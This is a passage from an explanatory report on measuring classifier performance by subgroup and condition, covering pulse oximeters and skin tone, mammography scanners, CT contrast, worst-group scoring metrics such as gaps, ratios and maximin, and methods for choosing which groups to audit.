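Age is different, because 64 of the 117 models differed significantly in AUROC between age groups within hospitals, which means they really were worse at telling sick from healthy at some ages. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes poor results among patients under 40 to scarce data. These patients had the lowest F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right, of any age group in three collections. Their score was 0.339 in the collection where they made up 6% of patients and 0.622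 where they made up 32%. But the F1 score also falls when a disease is rarer, as Sutariya and Petersen point out, and younger patients tend to be healthier. Part of the gap could therefore appear even if a model detected disease equally well at every age.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It works as a classifier when patients use a cut-off to decide whether to seek care. During the covid-19 pandemic, England's health service lent oximeters to patients at home and told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below.

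Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five of the models the service had supplied. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples taken at the same moment, and measured skin tone with an optical instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

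That small shift led to many more missed cases. When a patient's true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the oximeter could still show more than 94%, so the patient would not know to seek help. Depending on the device, this happened in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. False alarms were less common for darker skin, because higher readings trigger fewer alarms overall.

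The industry's standard measure of accuracy hardly registers the problem. It is the root mean square error,

$$A_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{b^2 + s^2}$$

where $b$ is the average error and $s$ is the random scatter of readings around it. Suppose the scatter is 3 points. For a group with no average error, $A_{\mathrm{RMS}}$ is 3.0. For a group whose readings are 1.5 points too high, it is about 3.35, which looks almost as good. But if the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a patient with a true level of 92% gets a reading above 94% rises from 25% to 43%.

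Averaging over all oxygen levels hides the gap further. The devices read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. Darker skin raised the readings, which made them more accurate for well patients and less accurate for patients in danger. Martin and colleagues found no consistent relation between skin tone and $A_{\mathrm{RMS}}$, the only accuracy measure in the current international standard. The standard requires tests on ten people and does not mention skin tone.

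*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* traces the missed cases to the oximeters' light sources, which emit a range of wavelengths instead of a single one, and to the calibration procedure that US regulators require.

Earlier evidence supports this finding, though it used race as a stand-in for skin tone. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study in which 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen despite readings of 92% to 96%. The rates Martin and colleagues measured may not apply exactly to home use, because critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the error.

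### Accuracy in other places

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for classifiers that face conditions different from those in their training data, scores satellite image classifiers by region. In its FMoW (Functional Map of the World) task, a classifier must identify which of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge, appears in an image. The score is the classifier's accuracy in its worst region among Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The test images are more recent than the training images, so the score also reflects changes over time.

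*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) tested many models on this task and found that they generally did worst on Africa. Scarce data may be part of the reason, because Africa has fewer of the 76,863 training images than any other region except Oceania. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because models usually do better on Oceania, which has even fewer images. African buildings may differ more from the training images of the same category, or may be harder to identify from above.

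Researchers still use the worst-region score. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports it alongside overall accuracy, but counts images from a leftover category called "Other" only towards overall accuracy. A failure confined to those images would not affect the worst-region score.

Medical AI also loses accuracy when it moves. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compared AI with human practitioners in real clinical settings:

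| Where the AI was tested | AI accuracy | Practitioners' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as its development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| All settings | 81.7% | 77.8% |

The AI's accuracy was almost nine percentage points lower in unfamiliar settings, where it no longer outperformed the practitioners. The practitioners' accuracy was only one point lower there, which makes it less likely that the patients were simply harder to diagnose, although different practitioners worked in each setting. The overall figure barely reflects the AI's drop. If it is a weighted average of the figures for the two settings, the unfamiliar ones account for only about a seventh of the weight.

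### Scanners and scan settings

A classifier can also fail on particular machines within a single screening programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI program on 22,673 breast scans from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, taken on machines from three manufacturers. The program scores each scan from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues first chose a single threshold for all three machines, then a separate one for each. The table shows the share of cancers detected.

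| Scanner | Cancers | Radiologists | AI, shared threshold | AI, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 83.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 94.3% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| All | 130 | 88.5% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

At the shared threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips scans. Radiologists had found all 12, so the images contained usable signs of cancer. This comparison favors the radiologists, because the study counted only cancers that they found or that were discovered within a year. The program gave Philips scans much lower scores, with a median of 3 compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Lowering the threshold for Philips scans to compensate recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers.

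The likely cause is a shortage of Philips scans in the training data. An executive of the company that makes the program told Blum and colleagues that its roughly six million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The sensitivity on Philips scans is uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval at the shared threshold runs from 48% to 81%.

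Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would have hidden most of this gap. At the shared threshold, it was 80.5% for Philips and 83.7% for Siemens. The two figures were close because the program's low scores for Philips scans also meant few false alarms.

An average call-back rate can hide differences even between two scanners from the same manufacturer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's program on the scans of 115,973 British women. It found more cancers than the first human reader and showed no systematic gaps by age, ethnicity or deprivation. It would have called back 6.5% of women overall, but the rate was 10.9% on a newer Hologic scanner, used for only 4% of the women, and 6.3% on an older Hologic model. When Kelly and colleagues later ran the program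 at 12 London sites without letting it affect care, it flagged more than 11% of women at first, and they had to adjust the threshold.

Scan settings can matter more than the machine. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 programs for detecting pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans from six sources. Before many CT scans, staff inject a contrast agent, a dye that makes organs and blood vessels stand out. The following results are for scans from northern California.

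| Program | Tumours found with dye in the veins | Tumours found without dye |
|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | 71.4% | 13.9% |
| Swin UNETR-S | 85.7% | 5.6% |
| ResEnc | 46.4% | 5.6% |

Swin UNETR-S found 46.4% of tumours when averaged over these two settings and an earlier stage of the dye's passage, a figure that reflects neither its best setting nor its worst. The percentages are consistent with 28 tumour scans with dye in the veins and 36 without. These groups are small, but a gap of this size is very unlikely to be chance. The main cause is probably a weaker signal, since a tumour may look much like the tissue around it without the dye.

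*BenchX* also reports severe failures among Black and Pacific Islander patients, but the evidence for these is much weaker. In the collection with the best records of race, every program found either none or half of the tumours in Black patients, and either none or all of those in Pacific Islanders. These results would occur if the test included two tumour scans from Black patients and one from a Pacific Islander.

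Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with heart ultrasound in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*. Their labelled data included only 27 scans of Black patients and 43 of Asian patients. Each of the three test sets held four or five scans of Black patients and six or seven of Asian patients. For Black patients, the confidence interval for one model's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. They concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the model worked for these groups.

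### Radar and roadside conditions

In the 1990s, military radar researchers designed tests that included changes in conditions. The American MSTAR programme (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) collected radar images of tanks and other vehicles to test programs that identify them. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. The usual test changes the radar's downward viewing angle only from 17 to 15 degrees. Extended operating conditions involve larger changes, for example to the viewing angle, the vehicle's equipment, the terrain or the sensor.

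Programs that identify almost every vehicle under standard conditions do worse under extended ones, especially after a large change in viewing angle. A radar image consists largely of bright reflections from edges and corners, which shift or vanish when the angle changes, so these failures come mostly from unfamiliar signals. In the public MSTAR images, the background also tends to differ between vehicle types, so a program can learn to recognise the ground around a vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. This raises its score on test images with the same backgrounds, and the reliance on background shows only when the terrain changes.

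Pedestrian detectors face similar changes. Darkness and fog weaken the camera's signal, and a child or a distant adult covers fewer pixels than a nearby adult. If a detector misses more children than adults, the reason could be their size in the image or a shortage of children in the training data. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall in the image would help separate the two explanations, which a breakdown by age alone would not do.

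### What a demographic breakdown would have missed

A breakdown by age, sex and race would have shown the differences in chest X-ray errors, but some of the difference between hospitals would have looked like a difference between races. It would probably have missed the problem with Philips scanners, since the women screened on each machine were of similar age. Kelly and colleagues ran a demographic breakdown, and it did not show the high recall rate on the newer scanner. A demographic breakdown also would not have shown the tumours missed on CT scans without dye, or the loss of accuracy in unfamiliar hospitals. In NIST's results for airport kiosks and the chest X-rays with support devices that Bissoto and colleagues examined, the conditions of the image also defined the failing group.

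A breakdown by device alone has the opposite weakness, since it would hide the oximeters' different miss rates by skin tone. On the worst device for each skin tone, the miss rate was 26.9% for lighter skin and 62.2% for darker skin. But the choice of device mattered just as much. Darker-skinned patients had a miss rate of 7.6% with the best oximeter, well below the rate for lighter-skinned patients with the worst one, so finding the patients at greatest risk required both skin tone and device model.

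## How is the worst group scored?

Besides worst-group accuracy, auditors use gaps, ratios, minimum standards and several kinds of average. These scores can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose three groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of cases. Classifier A is right on 98%, 97% and 80% of their cases, and classifier B on 95%, 95% and 92%. A's average accuracy is 96.85% and B's is 94.85%, but A's worst-group accuracy is 12 points lower than B's.

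### The scores and their formulas

Write $a_g$ for the accuracy in group $g$, $e_g = 1 - a_g$ for its error rate and $p_g$ for its share of cases. Three scores compare the groups directly:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g \qquad \text{gap} = \max_g a_g - \min_g a_g \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\min_g a_g}{\max_g a_g}$$

Under a floor $f$, a classifier passes if $a_g \ge f$ for every group and fails otherwise. An average weighted by stakes is the expected cost per case, $\sum_g p_g c_g e_g$, where $c_g$ is the cost of an error in group $g$.

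Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean error over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. With a finite set of groups it is

$$W_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_g p_g \max(e_g - \eta,\, 0)\right\}$$

where the best $\eta$ is the error rate at the edge of the worst fraction. For classifier A and the worst 10% of cases, half of that fraction comes from the group with 20% error and half from the group with 3% error, so the mean is 11.5%.

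| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.85% | 94.85% | A |
| Mean of the three group accuracies | 91.7% | 94.0% | B |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 92% | B |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points | B |
| Ratio of lowest to highest accuracy | 0.82 | 0.97 | B |
| Ratio of highest to lowest error rate | 10 | 1.6 | B |
| Floor of 90% | Fails | Passes | B |
| Mean error over the worst 10% of cases | 11.5% | 6.5% | B |
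| Cost per 100 cases, if errors in the smallest group cost 5 and others 1 | 7.15 | 6.75 | B |

B wins most rows, but some of these results depend on a number the auditor picks. With a floor of 80%, both classifiers pass, and A wins because its average is higher. B has the lower mean error over the worst fraction of cases only if that fraction is below one third.

Unlike the other scores, the gap and the ratio improve when the best-served group gets worse. A classifier with 80% accuracy in every group has a gap of zero and a ratio of 1, although no group does better than under A and two do much worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. In their example, a developer has already raised a cancer program's sensitivity for Black patients as far as is practical, and then closes the remaining gap by missing more cancers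 in white patients. They recommend a floor for every group instead, because lowering one group's result never helps meet it.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) points out that the worst group's accuracy also limits the gap between groups. If the worst group has 92% accuracy, no other group can be more than 8 points ahead. However, a gap of zero is compatible with any accuracy.

A ratio can reveal a disparity that looks trivial as a difference. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of false positive rates of 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants. The difference is one percentage point, but Black defendants face twice the risk. Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They asked five teams of researchers why they had used differences,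 and all five said they had followed earlier papers.

However, a ratio should compare error rates rather than accuracies when accuracy is high. A's accuracy ratio of 0.82 obscures the fact that one group's error rate is ten times another's. Ratios of error rates, though, become unstable when an error rate is near zero. Microsoft's gender classifier made no errors on lighter-skinned men in the 2018 audit, so any error in another group would have given an infinite ratio.

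### A guarantee against any mix

The highest group error equals the highest average error that any mix of the same groups can produce. Let $q_g$ be the groups' shares in some future population, which add up to 1. Then

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\, e_g = \max_g e_g$$

Sagawa and colleagues derive this from linear programming, where the optimum always lies at a corner of the set of possible group mixes. Each corner here is a population made up of a single group.

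B's average accuracy is therefore at least 92% for any mix of groups, while A's could fall to 80%. If the smallest group grows and the other two keep their proportions, B's average overtakes A's once that group exceeds about 19% of cases.

The choice of weights also changes rankings in practice. NIST tests programs that estimate a person's age from a photograph, and Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results* compares the September 2026 figures under two weightings. Regula's program has a lower average error than ROC's when every age counts equally (3.00 years versus 3.26), but a higher one when every photograph counts equally (2.58 years versus 2.32). The ranking reverses because ROC's program does worst at the oldest ages, where NIST has few photographs.

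The guarantee can fail if the mix of cases within a group changes. Suppose four-fifths of the smallest group are easy cases, which B gets right 98% of the time, and one-fifth are hard cases, which it gets right 68% of the time. Together they give the measured 92%. At a hospital where half of the group are hard cases, B's accuracy for the group falls to 83%, which is below its worst-group score.

### What the errors cost

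In 10,000 cases, A makes 215 errors in the two larger groups and 100 in the smallest. B makes 475 and 40. Switching from A to B prevents 60 errors in the smallest group and adds 260 elsewhere. If all errors are equally harmful, A is the better choice. B is better only when an error in the smallest group is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as an error in the others.

Such a difference is plausible when the errors are of different types. B is clearly better if the 60 errors are missed tumours and the 260 are unnecessary follow-up scans, but A is clearly better if the types are reversed.

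Costs can also reverse the worst-group ranking. If an error in the largest group costs more than four times as much as an error elsewhere, that group has the highest expected cost per member under B, and this cost exceeds the highest for any group under A. So neither the average nor the worst-group choice is best for every set of costs.

Some proposals combine error costs with a limit on inequality between groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) weights errors by cost and by group, and requires the false negative rates of any two groups to differ by no more than a set tolerance. Someone has to choose the weights and the tolerance, and people on different sides of a decision may disagree about how serious the same error is.

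### When accuracy is the wrong quantity

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but harm them in different ways. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. In the first group, the classifier misses 50 of the ill people and raises no false alarms. In the second, it finds everyone who is ill but flags 50 healthy people. Accuracy is 95% in both. Grazioso et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, warn that equal accuracy can therefore hide severe bias.

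One remedy is to also divide each group by the true label, as Sagawa and colleagues did with CelebA. The lowest accuracy in the example then becomes 50%, for ill people in the first group. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, notes that its groups are based only on ethnicity or sex, while the methods it compares itself with also split groups by the true label. Worst-group accuracies from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

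The definition of "worst" can vary. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) finds the lowest of four accuracies for each attribute, such as sex, and averages these minimums over all attributes. A score of 80% could be the average of 95% for one attribute and 65% for another.

The harm from each type of error depends on how the classifier is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two uses of face recognition. When police scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants, a false positive can lead to a wrongful arrest. When a government checks visa compliance, a false negative can make someone appear to have broken the rules and could lead to their deportation.

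The worst group can also change with the threshold, as it did in the British police test. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a method that adjusts a classifier's decisions after training. On average, the method lowered accuracy in the worst intersectional group by 13.3 percentage points, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2. Much of the apparent loss came from exchanging one type of error for the other.

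Scoring groups on only one type of error is not enough. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) observe in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a classifier that always answers no has a false positive rate of zero in every group. They therefore limit each group's false positive rate and minimize overall error within that limit.

### The case for scoring by the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls held that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible, a principle often called maximin because it maximises the minimum. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies this principle to machine learning by treating accuracy as a resource to distribute. In an average, small gains for enough other people can offset any loss to a small group. Rawls also thought his principle would be stable, because it gives minorities a reason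 to accept the arrangement.

Hashimoto and colleagues add a practical argument, which is that people leave a service that fails them. In their model, the number of users in group $g$ changes from one round to the next as

$$\lambda_g^{(t+1)} = \lambda_g^{(t)}\,\nu(e_g) + b_g$$

where $\nu(e_g)$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as error rises, and $b_g$ is the number who join. If the share who stay is $1 - e_g$, the group settles at $b_g / e_g$ users. With 100 people joining each round, a group with 2% error settles at 5,000 users and a group with 20% error at 500. The developers then retrain on data from the users who remain. The smaller group now has less influence on the average, so its error can rise again and drive out more people.

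This can happen even when the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 users with similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, small chance differences grew until, after 500 rounds, one group had almost disappeared. When they trained for the worst case instead, accuracy for the minority group stayed at about 80%.

The researchers also asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets in African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete program. Each worker rated the program and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers fed the answers into their model. Compared with ordinary training, training for the worst case raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The majority's results fell slightly. This is modest evidence about real users,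 because the workers copied tweets assigned to them and only stated what they would do.

The argument is also weaker where people cannot leave. Someone whose photograph is in a police database cannot withdraw it when the program makes mistakes. The case for maximin then rests on fairness and on the guarantee against a changing mix of groups. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions. The method works without group labels and protects whichever people have high error, and these may not be the people known to face discrimination.

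### When one group decides everything

Maximin scores a classifier only on its worst group, however many people are in the others. A classifier D with 92.1% accuracy in all three groups beats B on worst-group accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. In 100,000 cases, D makes 5 fewer errors than B in the smallest group and 2,755 more in the other two. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their position is open to the same objections as Rawls's, including the charge that maximin is extremely averse to risk. The economist John Harsanyi argued instead for a form of utilitarianism with diminishing returns, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

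Defenders of worst-group scoring can soften the rule. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) blends each group with the whole population before looking for the worst result. In the example, giving the whole population a weight of 4% is enough to make B better than D. Diana and colleagues set a maximum error for every group and choose the classifier with the lowest overall error among those that meet it. With a maximum of 8%, they would choose B. They note that a small increase in the maximum can sometimes greatly reduce overall error.

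A softer rule still has trouble with a group that is unusually hard to classify. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) illustrate this in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* with a choice between two estimates, 0.3 and 0.6, for a quantity in two groups. In the first group, the quantity is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the best estimate, 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25.

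| Estimate | Error in first group | Error in second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Maximin selects 0.6 because this lowers the highest group error from 0.29 to 0.26. The choice greatly increases the first group's error to slightly reduce the second group's, most of which is unavoidable.

Agarwal and Zhang propose subtracting the lowest error that any available model achieves in a group from each model's error there, then comparing the models' highest excess. The highest excess is 0.03 for the estimate of 0.3 and 0.21 for the estimate of 0.6, so the choice reverses. But they give a case in which maximin does better. One model has errors of 50% and 90% in two groups, a second has errors of just over 50% and 40%, and a third has errors of 0% and 100%. Because the third model makes the first group's baseline 0%, the excess-error rule picks the first model,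 accepting 90% error in the second group to avoid a negligible increase in the first.

Auditors rarely know the lowest achievable error. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that the worst case is hard to define because achievable performance differs between groups of patients. Subtracting unavoidable error may be fair to the classifier's developers, but a patient whose illness is hard to detect still goes undiagnosed. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the classifier for such patients needs the full error rate.

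### The score depends on how groups are cut

Merging two groups can reverse the ranking of A and B. If an auditor merges the 5% group with the 70% group, A's accuracies become 96.8% and 97%, and B's become 94.8% and 95%. A's worst group now scores two points higher than B's. *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to the widely used Fairlearn toolkit, similarly warns that the choice of cut-offs for continuous properties such as skin tone can conceal a problem.

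Splitting groups can lower the worst-group score but never raise it. A group's accuracy is the average of its parts, so at least one part scores no higher than the whole. A classifier tested on 400 groups will therefore tend to have a lower worst-group score than one tested on four, even if it is no worse. Small samples exaggerate this difference.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, suggest averaging the accuracy of the three worst groups when there are many groups. On image collections with 64 groups, they used this average to choose between versions of a model before the final test. On five of six collections, the chosen model had higher final worst-group accuracy than one chosen by the single worst group. For bird images, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.2% to 94.2%. But with only four groups, averaging the worst three is close to taking the ordinary mean.

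*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) does not name groups. It uses conditional value at risk to find the highest average error in any subpopulation above a minimum size, defined by attributes such as age and race. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the paper sets the minimum at 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The auditor must first estimate how error varies with the attributes, because if cases were sorted by whether the classifier was actually right, the worst 3% of A's cases would all be errors. The method finds combinations of attributes that a fixed list would miss, but the auditor still chooses the attributes and the minimum size, and a failing group below that size can go undetected.

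## How should the groups to measure be chosen in advance?

An auditor can't measure every possible group, because the number of groups grows much faster than any test set. Suppose each case has six recorded attributes, such as age band, skin tone, camera, lighting, weather and region, and each attribute has four values. Then $4^6 = 4{,}096$ groups specify all six. A group may also leave some attributes open, as "older people in fog" does. That gives each attribute five options, for a total of $5^6 - 1 = 15{,}624$ groups after subtracting the one that leaves everything open. In general, with $k$ attributes of $v$ values each, the number of groups that specify exactly $t$ attributes is

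$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t$$

| Attributes specified | Groups | Average cases per group in a test set of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 240 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 313 |
| 4 | 3,840 | 78 |
| 5 | 6,144 | 20 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 5 |

With five cases in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in every group would still score 80% or lower in about four out of ten groups of that size. Real cases are also spread unevenly, so many of the smallest groups would be empty. The auditor therefore has to choose which groups to measure, and may never discover a failure in a group left out.

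### The decisions behind an evaluation

The choice of groups depends on several other decisions, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes, starting with the evaluation's purpose. An evaluation can aim to show that a performance gap exists or to find its cause, and it can concern people the system has already judged or people it may judge later. It can also be confirmatory, testing a hypothesis stated beforehand, or exploratory, looking for patterns worth testing. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, because a confirmatory one has to account for everything else that affects performance.

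When a company uses face recognition to let employees into its building, the program's developers can test each component. Outsiders can usually see only the outputs, but they may be more credible. A laboratory test is cheaper than a test at the door, but it leaves out the lighting there and the decisions of any guard who can overrule the program. The test should count both false positives, which let strangers in, and false negatives, which shut employees out. If it uses only photographs in which the program has already detected a face, it will miss the people whose faces the program can't detect.

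The source of the data limits which groups an auditor can measure. Existing datasets are cheap, but they often contain few members of rare groups and may not record who belongs to them. Collecting images from the web, as the 2018 audit did with portraits of parliamentarians, gives the auditor more choice over whom to include, but the people shown have usually not consented. A system's own records match the conditions in which it is used, but the auditor can't control how many members of each group they contain. Recruiting volunteers lets the auditor balance the groups and ask people how they identify. It is the most expensive option, and it puts much of the burden on members of disadvantaged groups.

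Groups can differ in more than the property that defines them. NIST found a higher false negative rate for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the time between the two photographs in each pair may also have differed between the groups. An auditor can hold such a factor constant, but this can hide a gap. For example, poor lighting impairs face detection more for people with darker skin, so testing only in good light would make a face detection program look fairer than it is. Barocas and colleagues consider testing a range of values the most conclusive approach, but this again multiplies the number of groups. Pfohl and colleagues recommend also stating any assumptions about why the groups differ.

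### Legal and social categories

Many auditors choose groups that law or society already recognises. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, gave Black and white defendants. Barocas and colleagues explain that auditors often focus on disadvantaged groups because poor performance can compound existing injustices. The results are also easy for the public to understand.

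However, these categories may have little to do with how a program fails. If a face recognition program does badly on a hairstyle that is more common among women, a breakdown by gender will show a gap but not its cause, and it will hide the program's poor performance on men with the same hairstyle. A breakdown by race, sex and age can also miss gaps related to other properties, such as income. Barocas and colleagues cite a test of six object-recognition programs on photographs of household objects from fifty countries. All six were much less accurate on photographs from lower-income countries and households.

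### Known mechanisms of failure

An auditor can instead choose groups based on the physics of the sensor, the anatomy of the patient or the make-up of the training data. Pulse oximeters shine light through skin, so skin tone is an obvious property to test. For a tumour detector, CT scans without contrast dye are an obvious group. This approach tends to produce a short list, and a failure in one of the groups suggests where to look for a remedy.

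To choose groups by the mechanism behind a failure, someone has to know the mechanism first. Few people would have guessed that an X-ray classifier would miss most enlarged hearts in images that tended to show support devices. Someone who knew which machines had supplied the training scans could have predicted the mammography program's trouble with Philips scanners, but a hospital that buys such a program may not have this information. Developers are therefore better placed than outsiders to choose groups this way.

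### Hazard analysis of the conditions of use

Safety engineers look for possible failures more systematically. In automated driving, they first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system has to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. Nobody can list every driving situation in this domain, so Wiesbrock requires tests to cover at least the essential ones.

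The international standard ISO 21448 requires developers to examine triggering conditions. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, describe these as conditions that set off a system reaction contributing to dangerous behaviour. For example, rain would be a triggering condition if it made a detector report a car that wasn't there and the vehicle braked in response. Each triggering condition can serve as a group in a disaggregated evaluation, much like the extended operating conditions in military radar tests.

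In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied an established hazard analysis method to computer vision. They divided the path from the light source to the vision program into seven parts and described these with 52 parameters, such as light intensity. They then combined every parameter with each of 17 guide words, such as "more" or "no", and worked out what each of the 884 combinations could mean. For example, "more" light intensity can mean an overexposed image. "No" texture means an object looks uniform, so a program has nothing to match between two pictures of it. The work took a year and produced a list of 947 entries.

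Experts tested the list on programs that estimate distance by comparing images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant, but three standard test collections contained only 34, 57 and 76 of them (12% to 26%). The experts also marked hazards in the images, and all six programs tested had higher error rates in the marked areas than in the images as a whole, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23. So the list did identify difficult conditions. *The missing link* (2021) suggests filtering the same list by vision task and operational design domain to select conditions for a vehicle's safety case.

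Testing a condition chosen in advance requires enough independent data from that condition. Patel and Jung studied programs that detect cars with LiDAR, a laser scanner, and reject their own most uncertain detections. In one test, they chose a threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below 10%. The share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, although AUROC did not fall. But the 968 rain frames came from only 24 recordings, each about 20 seconds long, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. When they counted recordings instead of frames, they could not tell whether the program met the limit in rain. Showing that the share of wrong detections is below 1% in a single condition would require at least 368 independent recordings, even if none contained an error, and the whole validation set had 150.

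Hazard analysis also misses hazards that its experts fail to imagine. ISO 21448 has a category for unsafe scenarios that are still unknown, which *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) calls "area 3".

### Combinatorial coverage

Combinatorial coverage, a method from software testing, depends less on imagination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of $t$ attribute values that appear in a dataset. In the example with six attributes, there are 240 pairs of values, such as darkness with fog. Each case contains 15 pairs, so covering all 240 takes at least 16 cases, and a well-designed set needs only a few more. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testers can find more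 than 90% of failures in ordinary software by testing combinations of two to four inputs.

Many software faults appear every time a certain combination occurs, so one test is enough to find them. But Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's performance also depends on how often a combination appeared in its training data. In their pilot study, uneven training data improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others, and adding data did not always help, so these counts are not enough to predict where a model will fail. One test case per pair can reveal an error, but measuring an error rate takes more cases. An auditor who wants error rates has to treat the 240 pairs as groups, which is feasible with an average of 1,250 cases in each.

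Measuring pairs of attributes can still miss failures that depend on more attributes. Suppose a classifier fails on every case in one fully specified group and on 2% of all other cases. If cases are evenly spread, that group makes up 1/256 of each pair it belongs to, so the pair's error rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. A failure that depends on three attributes is easier to detect because it affects a quarter of the cases in a pair.

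Coverage also depends on which attributes the dataset records and how evaluators divide them. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that testers have to divide continuous properties into a finite set of values. In disaggregated evaluation, badly placed cut-offs can also hide a failure. Some training methods can protect far more groups than an auditor could list, but they still need information that distinguishes the groups.

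### Finding out who belongs to each group

Hospitals don't routinely measure or record skin tone, so clinicians rely on race and ethnicity, which *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* calls misleading substitutes. Researchers mostly do the same. In the systematic review *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, 13 of the 23 oximeter studies classified patients by race and only 4 by skin tone.

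Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024) show in *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* that race is a poor substitute for skin tone. Staff at a Californian hospital rated the skin tone of 579 patients on a scale from 0 to 10 by comparing it with pictures of hands. Scores ranged from 1 to 9 (median 6) among patients who identified as Black and from 1 to 6 (median 2) among those who identified as white, so a patient with a score of 4 could belong to either group.

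Marlar and colleagues found no clinically significant link between skin tone and oximeter error. This is weak evidence against the errors that Martin and colleagues measured in patients with darker skin, because only 4% of the Californian patients scored 6 or higher for skin tone. The study also tested only one type of oximeter, and the patients came from trials sponsored by the oximeter's manufacturer.

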